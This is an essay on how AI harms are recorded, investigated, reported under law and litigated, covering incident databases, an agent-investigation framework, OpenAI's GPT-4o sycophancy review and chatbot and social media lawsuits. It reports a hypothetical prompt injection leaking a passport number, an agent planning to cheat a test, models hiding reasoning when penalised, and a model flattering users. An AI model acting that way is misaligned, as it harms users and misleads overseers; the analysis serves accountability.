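Aviation's accident records inspired the founders of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. The founders had no investigators, so they relied mainly on news coverage. Richards and colleagues analysed the whole database as of March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports about them. An entry requires only an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is "implicated", and a plausible argument that harm occurred is enough. As with the OECD's database, an entry does not establish that AI caused harm.

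The entries range from racist chatbots to wrongful arrests. Thirty-nine percent of incidents harmed members of the public going about their ordinary lives, and 35 percent harmed users. In 9.4 percent, neither the developer nor the deployer was known, and four-fifths of those involved deepfakes. Forty-one incidents were Tesla crashes. We can't tell from that number whether Tesla's software is more dangerous than a human driver without knowing how far the cars had driven.

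The database also reflects who contributes to it. It draws almost entirely on English-language media, and a few editors have submitted hundreds of reports each. Seven incidents concern police use of ShotSpotter, which locates gunfire from sound, and Richards and colleagues suspect that there are so many because a small group of editors is interested in the subject. One prolific contributor reported ending searches for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing or time ran out. The number of reports about an incident is therefore a poor measure of how serious it was.

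Companies have added little that journalists could not find out themselves. Editors tagged 163 reports as responses from those responsible, but only five were official statements that a company volunteered. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its launch in 2016. The companies did not explain in any of the five what they had learned or would do differently.

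Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined three databases and identified 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. They then selected the 1,901 involving companies that had filed reports with the US securities regulator both before and after the incident. After leaving out seven unusual cases, they sorted the rest by where the harm arose:

| Where the harm arose | Incidents | Share | Company never disclosed that type of risk |
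|---|---|---|---|
| The system's own capabilities | 1,107 | 58% | 44% |
| Its interaction with people | 472 | 25% | 58% |
| Its systemic effects on society | 315 | 17% | 60% |

One of the incidents resembles the *Courier*'s story on a larger scale. In November 2024, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had not disclosed that type of risk before and did not disclose it in its next filing.

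The shares in the table describe news coverage of large listed companies, and five of those companies account for 76 percent of the incidents. OpenAI is missing because it was privately owned, although the databases link it to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. A language model assigned the categories from the incident records and the articles they cite. It agreed closely with a human coder on a sample of 100, but the articles could still be wrong about what caused the harm.

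Companies' filings do little to fill the gaps. Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of system failures, but for only 2 percent of harms to the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that this is because filings are meant to inform investors, and harms that are spread across the public rarely give anyone a claim against the company. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents.

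### Harms without an event

Some systemic harms get into the databases, usually because someone can point to a date and a victim, as the Turkish outlets could, but many never do. If AI summaries raised the number of American newspapers closing in a year from 136 to 150, none of the closures would look like an AI incident. When a firm advertises six trainee posts instead of the ten it would have advertised without AI, there isn't even an event to report.

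*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) lists several unanswered questions, including when an incident begins and ends and how to count harm spread across many people. If a chatbot gives the same wrong dose of a medicine to 10,000 people, a database could record one incident or 10,000. That choice would greatly change how the chatbot compares with a product that injured 50 people in one accident.

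Companies may not be able to detect these harms by themselves. In one study of generative AI cloud services, people, rather than automated monitoring, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents. Sidhu and colleagues think that detecting some harms with diffuse effects depends entirely on reports from the people affected. But Smuha observed that those people often do not know they have been affected. Other dangerous industries systematically collect reports of near misses, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

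### Investigating an AI agent

Investigators can learn much more when they have access to the system itself. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a framework for failures of AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making purchases or writing software with little supervision. It divides possible causes into three groups:

- **System factors** come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, learning methods, standing instructions and the code that connects it to other software.
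- **Contextual factors** come from the particular situation, such as an unclear request, a faulty tool or a malicious web page.
- **Cognitive errors** are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts.

Suppose an agent booking a hotel reads a web page with hidden text telling it to email the user's passport number to a stranger, and it sends the email. The hidden text is a contextual factor, and the lack of a filter to catch it is a system factor. The agent's cognitive error is treating the text as an instruction. To test these explanations, investigators need a log of the agent's actions, documentation of the system, access to the system, and information about the agent's tools.

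With that access, they can come closer to observing the counterfactual than a crash investigator can. They could run the same task 100 times with the hidden text and 100 times without it. If the agent leaked the passport number 40 times with the text and never without it, the text was clearly a cause. They could then add a filter and see how far the number fell. This works for a short task with a fixed starting point, but they can't replay the months of conversation a user had with a chatbot.

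Some agents also write out their reasoning before they act, which gives investigators a record made at the time. Ezell and colleagues cite a case in which one of OpenAI's agents wrote out a plan to cheat on a test. But researchers found that penalising a model for writing such plans during training can lead it to hide what it is doing, so investigators need to know how the developers trained it.

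The framework itself can lead investigators to overlook organisational causes. Ezell and colleagues compare it with an aviation classification that has a separate level for organisational influences. Their own three groups include no such category, although development decisions count as system factors. An investigator who follows the framework closely will probably notice a missing filter more readily than management's decision to launch before the filter was ready.

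### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is one of the most detailed published reviews of an AI failure. It describes an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, excessively agreeable. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared the review to a good post-mortem of an outage.

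OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Before the launch, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy (excessive agreeableness). OpenAI had been discussing that risk for some time but had no test for it in its launch process. It decided to launch the update because users had responded well.

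OpenAI later described the launch as "the wrong call" and wrote that it should have paid closer attention to the testers who felt uneasy. Their unease may look decisive only in hindsight, because OpenAI does not report how often testers had felt the same way about updates that turned out to be harmless.

The lack of a sycophancy test is a stronger criticism, because it does not depend on knowing the outcome. OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged sycophancy. Research from 2023 had suggested that people may reward agreeable answers over correct ones, and this update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that guided training. The company also used those ratings to judge the trial with users. A model trained to get approval should do well in a trial that measures approval, so the good result was weak evidence that the update was safe. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy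 in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so a test for a known problem would very likely have been worth running.

OpenAI's account does not establish what caused the problem. Its early assessment was that several changes, including the new use of ratings, better use of memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial alone but "may have played a part" when combined. Engineers could test this by training versions of the model with each of the eight possible combinations of these three changes, but OpenAI reports no such experiment. Removing one change at a time would not be enough if either of two changes could cause the problem alone, because the problem would persist when only one was removed.

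It also gives no estimate of how many people the update harmed. If the update had set off a crisis in one user in a million, or about 500 people, the account would read the same. Restoring the earlier version doesn't show that it was safe. Adam Raine died about two weeks before the update, so the update played no part in his death, though an earlier version of ChatGPT may have.

Finally, OpenAI was reviewing its own decision, about a week after making it. It promised tests for sycophancy, a new trial phase for volunteers and a rule that bad behaviour could block a launch. These are sensible remedies for the problems it found. But it did not say whether deadlines or growth targets had influenced the launch, which an independent investigator would probably have asked about.

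### What companies have to report

Databases and voluntary reviews depend on what journalists notice and what companies choose to publish. Reporting laws could supply better evidence, but each has to specify how an AI system must be connected to a harm before a company has to report it. Sidhu and colleagues compare the main definitions:

| Definition | Connection between AI and harm | Must harm have occurred? |
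|---|---|---|
| OECD | An AI system's development, use or malfunction "directly or indirectly leads to" harm | Yes |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | An incident or malfunction "directly or indirectly leads to" death or other listed harms | Yes |
| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident" | For example, loss of control of a model "causing death or bodily injury" | Usually, though some deception of the developer counts without it |

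The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, offers its definition of an AI incident as a common standard, but this does not by itself require companies to report anything. The definition includes harm to communities from a "series of events", so in principle it could cover the gradual closure of local newspapers.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report once it has established a causal link, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", between the system and a serious incident. The provider must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, within 10 if someone has died, and within two if critical infrastructure has been seriously disrupted. An early report does not need to settle the cause. The European Commission's aims for this rule include detecting risks early and building public trust.

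As of December 2026, this duty applies to very little. Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, including those that determine which systems count as high-risk. The postponed rules will apply from December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices.

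A separate EU rule requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, including those behind the leading chatbots, to record serious incidents and report them "without undue delay". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the chapter containing this rule has applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later.

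The EU's AI Office has some of the powers of a crash investigator over the systems it supervises. It can inspect premises, seal records and order a company to keep data. But it uses these powers to enforce the law and can impose fines, so a company has more reason to be defensive than an airline talking to a safety board.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law is aimed at disasters, and its definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident.

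None of these laws would reliably reveal a small increase in a common harm. In the earlier example, ChatGPT raised the number of suicides among its users from 81,000 a year to 85,050. If it prevented no deaths and brought none forward, it caused about 5 percent of those 85,050 deaths. A company that judged each death separately could conclude in nearly every case that a causal link was unlikely, and report almost none of them. Even if it reported all of them, regulators could not detect the increase without comparing users with similar people who did not use ChatGPT.

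## How do courts decide whether an AI product caused an injury?

Someone who sues over an injury in the United States has to show that the product can cause that kind of harm and that it more likely than not caused theirs. A company, by contrast, can report an incident to a regulator without establishing the cause. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Instagram and YouTube had contributed to one young woman's depression and anxiety. Families have brought similar cases against OpenAI, but no court appears to have ruled yet on whether ChatGPT caused anyone's death or illness.

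### Proving that a product can do harm

Plaintiffs usually prove general causation through expert witnesses. Before trial, the judge decides whether each expert's reasoning is sound enough for a jury to hear, without deciding whether the expert is right. The jury later decides whom to believe.

Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025), a ruling by Judge Carolyn Kuhl, discusses two California appeals that show which expert evidence of causation judges allow. In the first, over the diabetes drug Onglyza, the plaintiffs' expert relied on a single randomised trial. Patients on the drug were hospitalised for heart failure more often, but the researchers warned that they had tested several outcomes and that this one might be a false positive. With ten independent outcomes and the usual 5 percent threshold, a harmless drug has a 40 percent chance of producing at least one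 false positive. The expert admitted that the result could be due to chance, and he did not consider other studies of patients that had found no link. The trial judge excluded his testimony and the appeal court agreed.

In the second case, *Garner v. BNSF Railway*, a son blamed diesel exhaust at work for his father's lymphoma. No study had linked the two directly. One expert estimated that exposure like the father's would cause between 2,864 and 3,875 extra cancers of all kinds per million people, and concluded that it had probably contributed to the father's lymphoma. The trial judge excluded the expert's testimony, but the appeal court reversed that decision in 2024. It held that inferring a cause from an association always takes judgement, and that the first victims of a new hazard should not lose their cases because the research is unfinished.

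California's courts rejected an expert who had a randomised trial and accepted one who had no direct study, because they were checking the experts' reasoning, not their conclusions. This approach should help people who sue over chatbots, since researchers have only begun to study them. It also makes courts more likely to wrongly blame a product, because a confident expert can make up for missing evidence.

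Many experts judge causation using nine considerations that the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill set out in 1965. They include how strong the association is, whether the exposure came first, and whether more exposure goes with more harm. The survey by Perlis and colleagues would not help a plaintiff much on that last point, because the heaviest users did not have the worst symptoms.

### Doubled risk and the individual case

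To prove specific causation, an expert looks at the plaintiff's own exposure and medical history, lists the possible causes of the injury and tries to rule out all of them except the product. This works well for mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes in most cases, but badly for depression, which has many possible causes that a doctor can rarely exclude.

Because the plaintiff must show that causation is more likely than not, some judges have required a relative risk above 2. In 1995 a federal appeals court applied this rule to Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, and the families suing could not show that it more than doubled the risk of limb defects. Other courts treat the relative risk as one piece of evidence among several. New Jersey's Supreme Court held in 1992 that a relative risk of 1.55 did not defeat a claim that asbestos had caused a man's colon cancer, because an expert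 might be able to rule out other causes in his case.

The figures in *Garner* imply an even lower relative risk. About 2 percent of Americans, or 20,000 per million, develop non-Hodgkin's lymphoma during their lives. Even if all 3,875 extra cancers were of that type, the relative risk would be 23,875/20,000, or about 1.2. Railway workers sue under a federal law with an unusually loose causal test, but the appeal court still did not require anything close to a doubled risk.

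A strict relative-risk threshold of 2 also produces large errors on both sides. Suppose 1,000 users of a product would have fallen ill without using it, and the product neither prevents nor hastens any illness. If 1,900 fall ill, the relative risk is 1.9 and none of them wins, though the product injured 900 people. If 2,100 fall ill, all of them can win, including the 1,000 whom the product did not injure.

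### But-for cause and substantial factor

Most American courts start with the but-for test. California courts instead ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, meaning that it contributed in more than a remote or trivial way. The two tests usually give the same answer, because California's standard jury instruction adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it.

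Judges can leave out that sentence when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the injury. If AI Overviews and another company's chatbot would each have closed the *Courier* alone, a jury using the substantial-factor test could find that both contributed, although neither is a cause under the but-for test.

### Suicide and other intervening acts

A but-for cause may not count in law if someone's later act breaks the chain between the conduct and the harm. Courts traditionally treated suicide as such an act because they regarded it as the person's own choice. They made exceptions for hospitals and jails, which have people in their care, and for defendants who had caused a mental state in which the person could not resist the impulse. A California appeal court accepted the second exception in *Tate v. Canonica* in 1960.

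Many courts now put more weight on whether the death was a foreseeable result of the defendant's carelessness. If a chatbot is dangerous because it may encourage suicidal users, suicide is the risk its maker should have guarded against. In response, a company could cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which California's Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to prevent his death. The flags on Adam Raine's conversations would help his parents prove that his death was foreseeable, but they don't show that he would have lived if OpenAI had acted on them.

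Unforeseeable acts by third parties can also break the chain of causation between a product and an injury. In *MDL 3047 First Order re School District Complaint*, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let most of the school districts' claims against social media companies proceed, but excluded some allegations because they depended on such acts.

### K.G.M. against Meta and YouTube

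The first jury to weigh these questions for social media heard the case of K.G.M., or Kaley, a 20-year-old Californian. She said she had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11, and that compulsive use had contributed to her depression, anxiety and distorted view of her body. Her case concerned feeds and design features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters, not chatbots, but it raised the same problem of a troubled teenager whose distress had several possible causes.

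Kaley's lawyers focused on design because Section 230, a federal law from 1996, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The jury therefore had to compare her life with an unusually specific alternative that nobody has ever observed, in which the same posts were available on a more carefully designed Instagram.

The companies argued that the plaintiffs' eleven experts on general causation could not separate the effects of design from those of content. In September 2025 Kuhl rejected this argument and admitted most of the experts, for three reasons. First, Section 230 does not protect a harmful design merely because the harm also required harmful posts. Second, an expert on general causation need only show that the design can cause harm, and the jury can separate the causes in a particular case. She compared the jury's task to deciding why an employee became depressed after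 being unlawfully dismissed while also going through a divorce. Third, many of the studies found an association between social media use and poor mental health regardless of the content participants viewed, which she thought pointed towards design.

The third reason is the weakest. Suppose that 10 percent of light users are depressed. Of 1,000 heavy users, 200 see posts that promote extreme dieting, and half of those become depressed. The other 800 are depressed at the same rate as light users. That makes 180 depressed heavy users, so a study that recorded only hours of use would find a relative risk of 1.8 "regardless of content", even though the posts caused all the additional depression. But infinite scroll may be the reason those 200 people saw so many of the posts, in which case the design and the posts are both but-for causes.

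The Los Angeles County Superior Court ruling also shows how much a judge may leave to the jury. The companies objected that one expert, Gary Goldfield, had combined many kinds of harm and all the platforms in one analysis. In a case about the painkiller acetaminophen, a federal judge had criticised experts for similarly pooling autism with other disorders. Judge Kuhl allowed Goldfield's analysis because these plaintiffs alleged a wide range of mental harm. She excluded only his opinion that the companies knew or should have known of the danger. Pooling can still mislead, because a feature that disrupts teenagers' sleep may have no effect on eating disorders.

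### The order of November 2025

The companies then asked Kuhl to decide the case without a trial. She refused on 5 November in the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (2025), because a judge may do that only when the parties have no real dispute about the important facts. Kaley had testified that infinite scroll harmed her and that autoplay contributed to her addiction. She also relied on an expert, Kara Bagot, who thought such features could cause the kinds of harm Kaley described. This evidence was enough for a jury to consider, though a user's own belief about why she became depressed is weak evidence of the cause.

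Kaley also claimed the companies should have warned users. The companies answered that no warning would have changed anything, and Meta pointed out that she had never read Instagram's terms of service. Her expert said the warnings should have been large and prominent. Her mother, who had learned of the dangers from the television programme *60 Minutes*, testified that she would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known earlier.

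The mother may well be right, but she gave that answer knowing how things had turned out. Her testimony also concerns a childhood without a phone, which would have removed the harmful posts along with the harmful design, so it supports the claim about warnings better than the claim about infinite scroll.

### The verdict and the appeals

The jury heard evidence for about five weeks. According to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), the companies stressed that Kaley's medical records indicated emotional and physical abuse at home, and that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. Her lawyers showed internal Meta documents. According to one memo, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, though Instagram's minimum age was 13. The memo is better evidence of what Meta knew about its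 young users than of what made Kaley ill.

On 25 March 2026 the jurors found by 10 votes to 2 that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in her harm. (California requires only nine of twelve jurors to agree in a civil case.) They awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share was $4.2 million (70 percent) and YouTube's was $1.8 million (30 percent). The jury considered only negligence because the court had held that social media platforms are not "products" under product liability law, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains.

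Kuhl denied the companies a new trial on 9 June. She found "substantial evidence that Plaintiff was harmed by the design features of Instagram", regardless of what content the plaintiff saw there, according to Insurance Journal. Meta and then YouTube filed notices of appeal in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

Higher courts could still overturn the verdict on Section 230 grounds, an issue federal appeals judges have so far avoided ruling on. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) describes an August decision that Meta and the other companies must wait to appeal until the lower court has finished with their cases. If the companies win on this point, it will be because the law protects them from the claim, and whether Instagram harmed Kaley will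 remain a separate question.

### What the jury decided

The jury decided that the design of two platforms contributed to the injury of one person, Kaley. It did not have to decide that the platforms were the main cause, or that Kaley would have been well without them.

The 70 percent figure divides responsibility between Meta and YouTube. It doesn't measure how much of her suffering came from her home life, and that share can't be worked out from the award either. The jurors could have reached $3 million by valuing all her suffering at $4 million and blaming the platforms for three-quarters of it, or by valuing it at $30 million and blaming them for a tenth.

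Also, no one can check how well the jurors separated design from content. Kuhl said the court had repeatedly told them not to consider content. But in the Duluth experiment, most people in the trial groups found the city negligent despite a similar instruction to ignore what they knew.

Haidt and Odgers disagree about how social media has affected teenagers as a population, and one verdict can't settle that scientific dispute. A feature that injured Kaley could have protected other teenagers and left the overall rate of depression unchanged. Social media could also be bad for teenagers on average even if it caused none of Kaley's troubles.

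Kaley's case was also a bellwether, a test case used to see how each side's arguments fare before a jury. Bellwethers help estimate what thousands of similar claims might cost, but their plaintiffs are not a random sample of teenagers, or even of teenagers who sue.

### The trials that followed

The second Los Angeles trial, against Meta and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, ended without a verdict. The plaintiffs again blamed features such as endless scrolling (CBS News, *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*, 2026). Meta settled on 30 October, during jury selection (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*). Three days later Snap settled with two plaintiffs, ending the trial (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*).

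Cases brought by public bodies have also ended in settlements. In February, a federal judge found that the Breathitt County school district in Kentucky had enough evidence to take social media companies to trial, according to MLex's *Social media companies fail to get judgment against school district* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the companies settled with the district in May, a month before the trial. About 1,200 similar cases remained.

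In August, Meta agreed to pay 29 states $17.1 billion to settle claims that it had hidden social media's harms to young people. The Associated Press's *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that the deal cut short a trial at which Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify. A federal judge approved the settlement the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

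Such a large payment isn't necessarily an admission that the product did the damage. A company that expects a 20 percent chance of losing $50 million can sensibly pay $10 million to avoid the trial, plus whatever it would have spent on lawyers, even if it thinks its product harmed nobody. Settlements also leave the public with fewer verdicts to learn from. If companies settle the cases they expect to lose, the remaining verdicts will make their products look safer than they are.

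### Where the ChatGPT cases stand

The lawsuits over ChatGPT are at a much earlier stage. San Francisco County Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), an order of 3 February, brought together twelve California cases, including the Raine case, under the number JCCP 5431. OpenAI supported the move, while Matthew Raine and another plaintiff opposed it. The judge recommended that the cases be heard in San Francisco and paused all twelve until the court system assigned a judge to manage them.

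The original petition alleges that several features of ChatGPT make users psychologically dependent on it, including its memory for intimate details, its human-like manner and its excessive agreement. It also alleges that chatbots can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users. This is a claim of general causation, and the published evidence for it is mostly case reports and hospital notes. Under *Garner*, a California judge might let an expert rely on such evidence.

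In November, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) described families in a San Francisco courtroom still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. As of early December 2026, the coordinated cases appear to have produced no verdict or ruling on causation.

A separate federal case concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly under ChatGPT's influence. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case or pause it for the related state proceedings, partly because the alleged harms differ. His decision concerned which court should hear the claims, and no ruling on causation appears to have followed. The killing makes causation harder to judge, because anything ChatGPT wrote could have led to the mother's death only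 through her son's act.

The chatbot plaintiffs have one advantage over Kaley, because Section 230 protects platforms from liability for what other people post and ChatGPT writes its own replies. Courts have not settled how far the law covers a chatbot's output. If it does not cover ChatGPT's replies, a jury could consider what ChatGPT wrote without having to separate the words from the product's design, though OpenAI may still argue that the constitutional right to free speech protects the replies.

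The first wrongful-death suit against a chatbot company, which the petition mentions, will not provide a precedent on causation either. A family sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026.

### When a harm has no plaintiff

All these cases began with an identifiable person who had died or fallen ill. A harm to society may have no identifiable victim, or it may have thousands who each lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer. Public bodies are the obvious plaintiffs in such cases, but they have to show that the law protects them against the loss.

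School districts in California, Florida, Washington and Rhode Island sued social media companies over the cost of students' mental health problems and disrupted classrooms. In November 2026 a California appeal court refused to revive their claims, agreeing with Kuhl's court that the districts could not sue for negligence or nuisance (Law360, *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*). At a hearing in August, the judges had questioned whether negligence law covers such costs (Dinzeo, 2026, *California court questions schools districts' bid to recover social media costs*).

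The usual obstacle is that negligence law seldom compensates one party for the financial consequences of an injury to another. In 2019 California's Supreme Court rejected claims from businesses that had lost customers when a huge gas leak drove thousands of people out of a Los Angeles suburb. Their losses were not in doubt, but the court saw no workable way to limit such claims. If a shop could sue, so could its suppliers, and then their suppliers. A school that hires counsellors for distressed students faces a similar objection.

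Goldman (2024), in *Court Dismisses School Districts’ Lawsuits Over Social Media “Addiction”*, supported the original ruling against the districts and added his own argument that they were blaming social media for problems with many overlapping social causes. He may be right, but the districts lost because of who was suing and for what. Neither that decision nor the Kentucky settlement shows whether the platforms did harm in the districts' classrooms.

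Unlike a person suing over an injury, a state can often seek penalties for deception under consumer protection law without proving that the deception made a particular person ill. A court can therefore punish a company for hiding a risk without establishing how much harm the risk did. The day before Kaley's verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms. Bernard and Hendrix observe that the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 make many of the same claims that states had made against Meta.

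Other harms from AI fall outside the law almost entirely. A voter who thinks a fake video decided an election shares that injury with the rest of the electorate, and federal courts generally dismiss such complaints. The owner of the *Courier* could hardly sue Google for negligence over a drop in clicks on her links. Publishers have tried antitrust law instead. Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, sued over AI Overviews in 2025, but it has to show that Google misused its market power, rather than that the summaries closed a newspaper.

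Replacing a worker with software is ordinarily legal. In every American state except Montana, an employer can generally dismiss a worker for any reason the law does not specifically forbid. The law forbids dismissal for reasons such as race or union activity, but not for replacement by software. Large employers must usually give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, and a union contract may add protections. The company that sold the software owes the worker nothing, because the law treats losses from better or cheaper competition as a normal part of business.

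People an employer never hired are in an even weaker position. In the earlier example, four applicants missed out because AI led a firm to advertise fewer trainee posts. If a perfect study identified those four by name, they would have stronger proof of specific causation than Kaley had, but they would still have no legal claim.

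## Which liability rules would reduce error?

A court that hears a claim over an AI product can be wrong about whether the product caused the harm and about whether the company was careless. No liability rule fixes both problems. Most rules either protect injured people by making companies more likely to pay for harm they didn't cause, or protect companies by leaving more injured people without compensation.

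### Negligence

Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it was careless. Learned Hand's formula, which the Duluth experiment used, compares the cost of a precaution with the expected loss, meaning the probability of harm multiplied by its size. The negligence rule protects a company whose reasonable decision turned out badly, provided that the jury estimates that probability correctly.

Suppose a company could have spent $300,000 on extra tests that would have prevented a $10 million accident. Before the launch, the accident has a 1 percent probability, so the expected loss is $100,000 and skipping the tests is reasonable. After the accident, hindsight leads a juror to put the earlier probability at 5 percent. The expected loss becomes $500,000, and the same decision counts as negligent even though the juror has correctly weighed the cost of the tests against the expected loss. The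 bias matters only for precautions that cost between $100,000 and $500,000, because less expensive ones are worth taking at either probability and more expensive ones at neither.

A negligence rule can also clear a careless company, because the injured person has to show what the company did wrong. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, reports that many legal scholars expect this to be infeasible in most cases because AI systems' decisions are so opaque.

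### Fixing the standard in advance

Rachlinski (2000) argues in *Heuristics and Biases in the Courts* that courts adapted to hindsight bias long before psychologists studied it. Because warning people about the bias hardly works, courts keep some evidence from jurors or rely on a standard that existed before the accident. American courts generally exclude evidence that a company repaired its product afterwards, since the repair makes the danger look obvious. They treat compliance with an industry's custom or a safety regulation as evidence of care, but doctors who followed prevailing medical custom are not liable at all.

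Rachlinski admits that courts may overreact when they exclude evidence of later repairs, because it can be relevant. He also finds that courts have adapted better in the kinds of cases that juries decide than in those that judges decide, perhaps because people notice biases more easily in others. That is a bad sign for Europe, where judges usually decide injury claims without a jury.

Industry custom is less useful for AI, since companies have been releasing chatbots for only a few years. A whole industry can also be careless. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats liable for not carrying working radios, although no general custom required them.

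A legislature could instead create a safe harbour, which protects any company that met a standard written in advance. Fewer careful companies would lose in court, but some careless ones would escape liability. A safe harbour built on OpenAI's standard tests, for example, would have protected the company when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

Companies might also stop looking for dangers outside the standard. In eighteenth-century England, trustees were safe from lawsuits if they bought investments on an official list, which at first contained only government bonds. Trustees therefore tended to choose low-risk, low-yield investments. To limit this problem, a legislature could give the standard an expiry date and withdraw protection from companies that knew of a specific danger. But then jurors would have to decide whether an email expressing concern showed that a company knew of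 the danger, and hindsight could affect that judgment too.

Another proposal is to split the trial, so that jurors decide whether the company was careful before they learn what happened. American courts often separate liability from damages, but Kamin and Rachlinski wrote in 1995 that splitting a trial to hide the outcome was unprecedented. Jurors would probably still guess that something had gone wrong, because there is a trial. Research that Kamin and Rachlinski cite suggests that split trials may reduce findings of liability, but this would be an improvement only if the companies that avoid liability had been careful. Hiding the outcome also removes some legitimate evidence of carelessness.

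### Why correcting for bias can backfire

Lawmakers could also accept that judges have hindsight bias and try to compensate for it. In *How to Design Auditor Liability When Judges Suffer from Hindsight Bias*, Bigus and Georgiou use a mathematical model to show why the obvious corrections can fail. They model accountants who audit companies' books, but the same reasoning could apply to an AI company deciding how much to spend on safety checks.

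Suppose that a company spends $x$ million dollars on checks, which leaves an expected loss from accidents of $100/(1+x)$ million. The total cost to society is

$$x + \frac{100}{1+x},$$

which is lowest at $x = 9$, where it equals 19. If the law requires $9 million of checks and judges measure effort correctly, the company spends exactly that and never pays damages.

Suppose that, after an accident, judges underestimate a company's spending on checks by $3 million. The company then has to spend $12 million to look as if it had spent $9 million. It will do so, because if it spent only $9 million, it would expect to pay another $10 million in damages. The extra $3 million of checks prevents only about $2.3 million of expected harm.

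| Judges underestimate effort by | Change to the rule | Company spends |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | None | $9 million |
| $3 million | None | $12 million |
| $3 million | Damages capped at 49% of the loss | $12 million |
| $3 million | Damages capped at 36% of the loss | $5 million |
| $3 million | Required spending lowered to $6 million | $9 million |
| $3 million | Required spending lowered to $4 million | $7 million |
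| $3 million | Required spending raised to $17 million | $9 million |
| $12 million | None | $9 million |

A cap on damages always leads to too much care or too little. Lowering the standard, for example by punishing only gross negligence, works only if the reduction exactly matches the bias.

When judges underestimate the company's effort by $12 million, it would have to spend $21 million to satisfy them. Spending $9 million and paying for any accidents is cheaper. Training that cut the bias to $3 million would make the company spend too much, because satisfying the judges would become the cheaper choice. Raising the standard to $17 million has the same effect as the larger bias. The company gives up trying to look careful and weighs the cost of checks against the harm they prevent.

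This remedy fails where courts can award punitive damages, as the jury did in Kaley's case against Meta and YouTube, because a company that expects to pay for more than the harm it causes will spend too much on prevention. The model also assumes that companies know how biased judges are and can afford to pay damages. It gives good reason to doubt that caps or training will help, but only weak support for holding AI companies to a standard they cannot meet.

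### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, compares this to the rule in many places that someone who keeps a tiger is liable for any injuries it causes. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that American law on unusually dangerous activities already offers a suitable framework for advanced AI.

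Strict liability removes the question of what the company should have foreseen, which is the question hindsight distorts most. It also helps people who were clearly injured but cannot show what the company did wrong. But they must still prove causation, which is as hard as it is under negligence, and the company pays for more of the courts' mistakes about it. Suppose courts wrongly blame a chatbot for 20 people's illnesses. If the company can show that it was careful in 10 of those cases, it pays 10 people under negligence and all 20 under strict liability.

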